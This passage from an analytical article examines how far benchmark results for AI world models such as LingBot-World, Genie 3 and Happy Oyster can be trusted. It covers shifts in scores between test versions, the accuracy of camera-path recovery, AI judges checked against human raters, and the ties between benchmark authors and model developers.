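| Genie 3, memory | 73.24 | 72.09 |
| Happy Oyster, mechanics | 78.60 | 45.50 |

Happy Oyster's score fell by 33 points when the test changed, which suggests that scores depend on the test as well as the model. Google and Alibaba may also have updated their systems between the two rounds, but LingBot-World's weights stayed the same and its physics score still fell by 16 points. Differences of a few points between models therefore deserve little weight. The gaps between LingBot-World and Genie 3 in physics and memory look reliable, since they were above 20 points in both rounds.

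Most of the action scoring depends on recovering the camera's path from generated video, which is harder than with real footage because the scene itself may bend. The researchers compared six programs, trying many thresholds for each video and keeping whichever agreed best with the commands. Even then, the best program recovered the exact command in 79.5% of frames on average, and the worst in 68.9%. In the remaining frames, either the model didn't follow the command or the program misjudged the camera's movement, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The program they chose did best on eleven of the twelve models but not on version 2.0, whose action score may be slightly too low as a result.

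The physics tests rely heavily on AI judges. Wang and colleagues had three people score 40 of the tasks and found that the automatic rankings of models closely matched the human ones, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on every measure. *WBench* reports 0.94 or more, from 400 annotators, though each comparison involved only four to six models. Rankings can agree even when individual scores are wrong. The check by Wang and colleagues also used only open models, so it did not cover Genie 3. Genie 3's lead on physical causality therefore rests on scores from their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is made by Genie 3's own developer, Google. The judge in *WorldRoamBench* comes from Alibaba.

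Alibaba's role goes beyond the judge. *WorldRoamBench* was led by researchers at Amap, the Alibaba unit that developed ABot-World-0, and *LongWM-Bench* also has several authors at Alibaba. Alibaba makes Happy Oyster too, but it acquired a 33% stake in Robbyant's parent, Ant Group, in 2019, so it has interests in both LingBot-World and competing models. The other benchmarks also have ties to model developers. Meituan makes LongCat-Video, one of the models in *WBench*. Yume-1.5's author list includes Kaining Ying, who is first author on *WBench*, and three people who worked on *WorldMark*.

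The rankings show no obvious favouritism. Happy Oyster came third in first-person play in *WorldRoamBench*, behind Genie 3 and Lyra 2.0, and fifth of eleven on global memory in the longer test. One design choice did help it. In the benchmark's earlier version, Happy Oyster's four third-person scores averaged 71.4, below Genie 3's 73.7, but multiplying by the control rate changed these to 60.2 and 57.0 and put Happy Oyster first. The rule is reasonable, since a game is hard to play when the character keeps disappearing, but other reasonable rules would have put a different model first.

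The tests also leave out most of what Robbyant added in July. *WorldRoamBench* covers only walking and looking around, not the actions and events that players trigger with text. Wang and colleagues likewise measured camera responses. The low memory scores are for the downloadable model, while Robbyant's hosted system has a more flexible cache that the company has not released.

Google can change the Genie 3 model behind its web page at any time, and nobody outside the company could then repeat the test.
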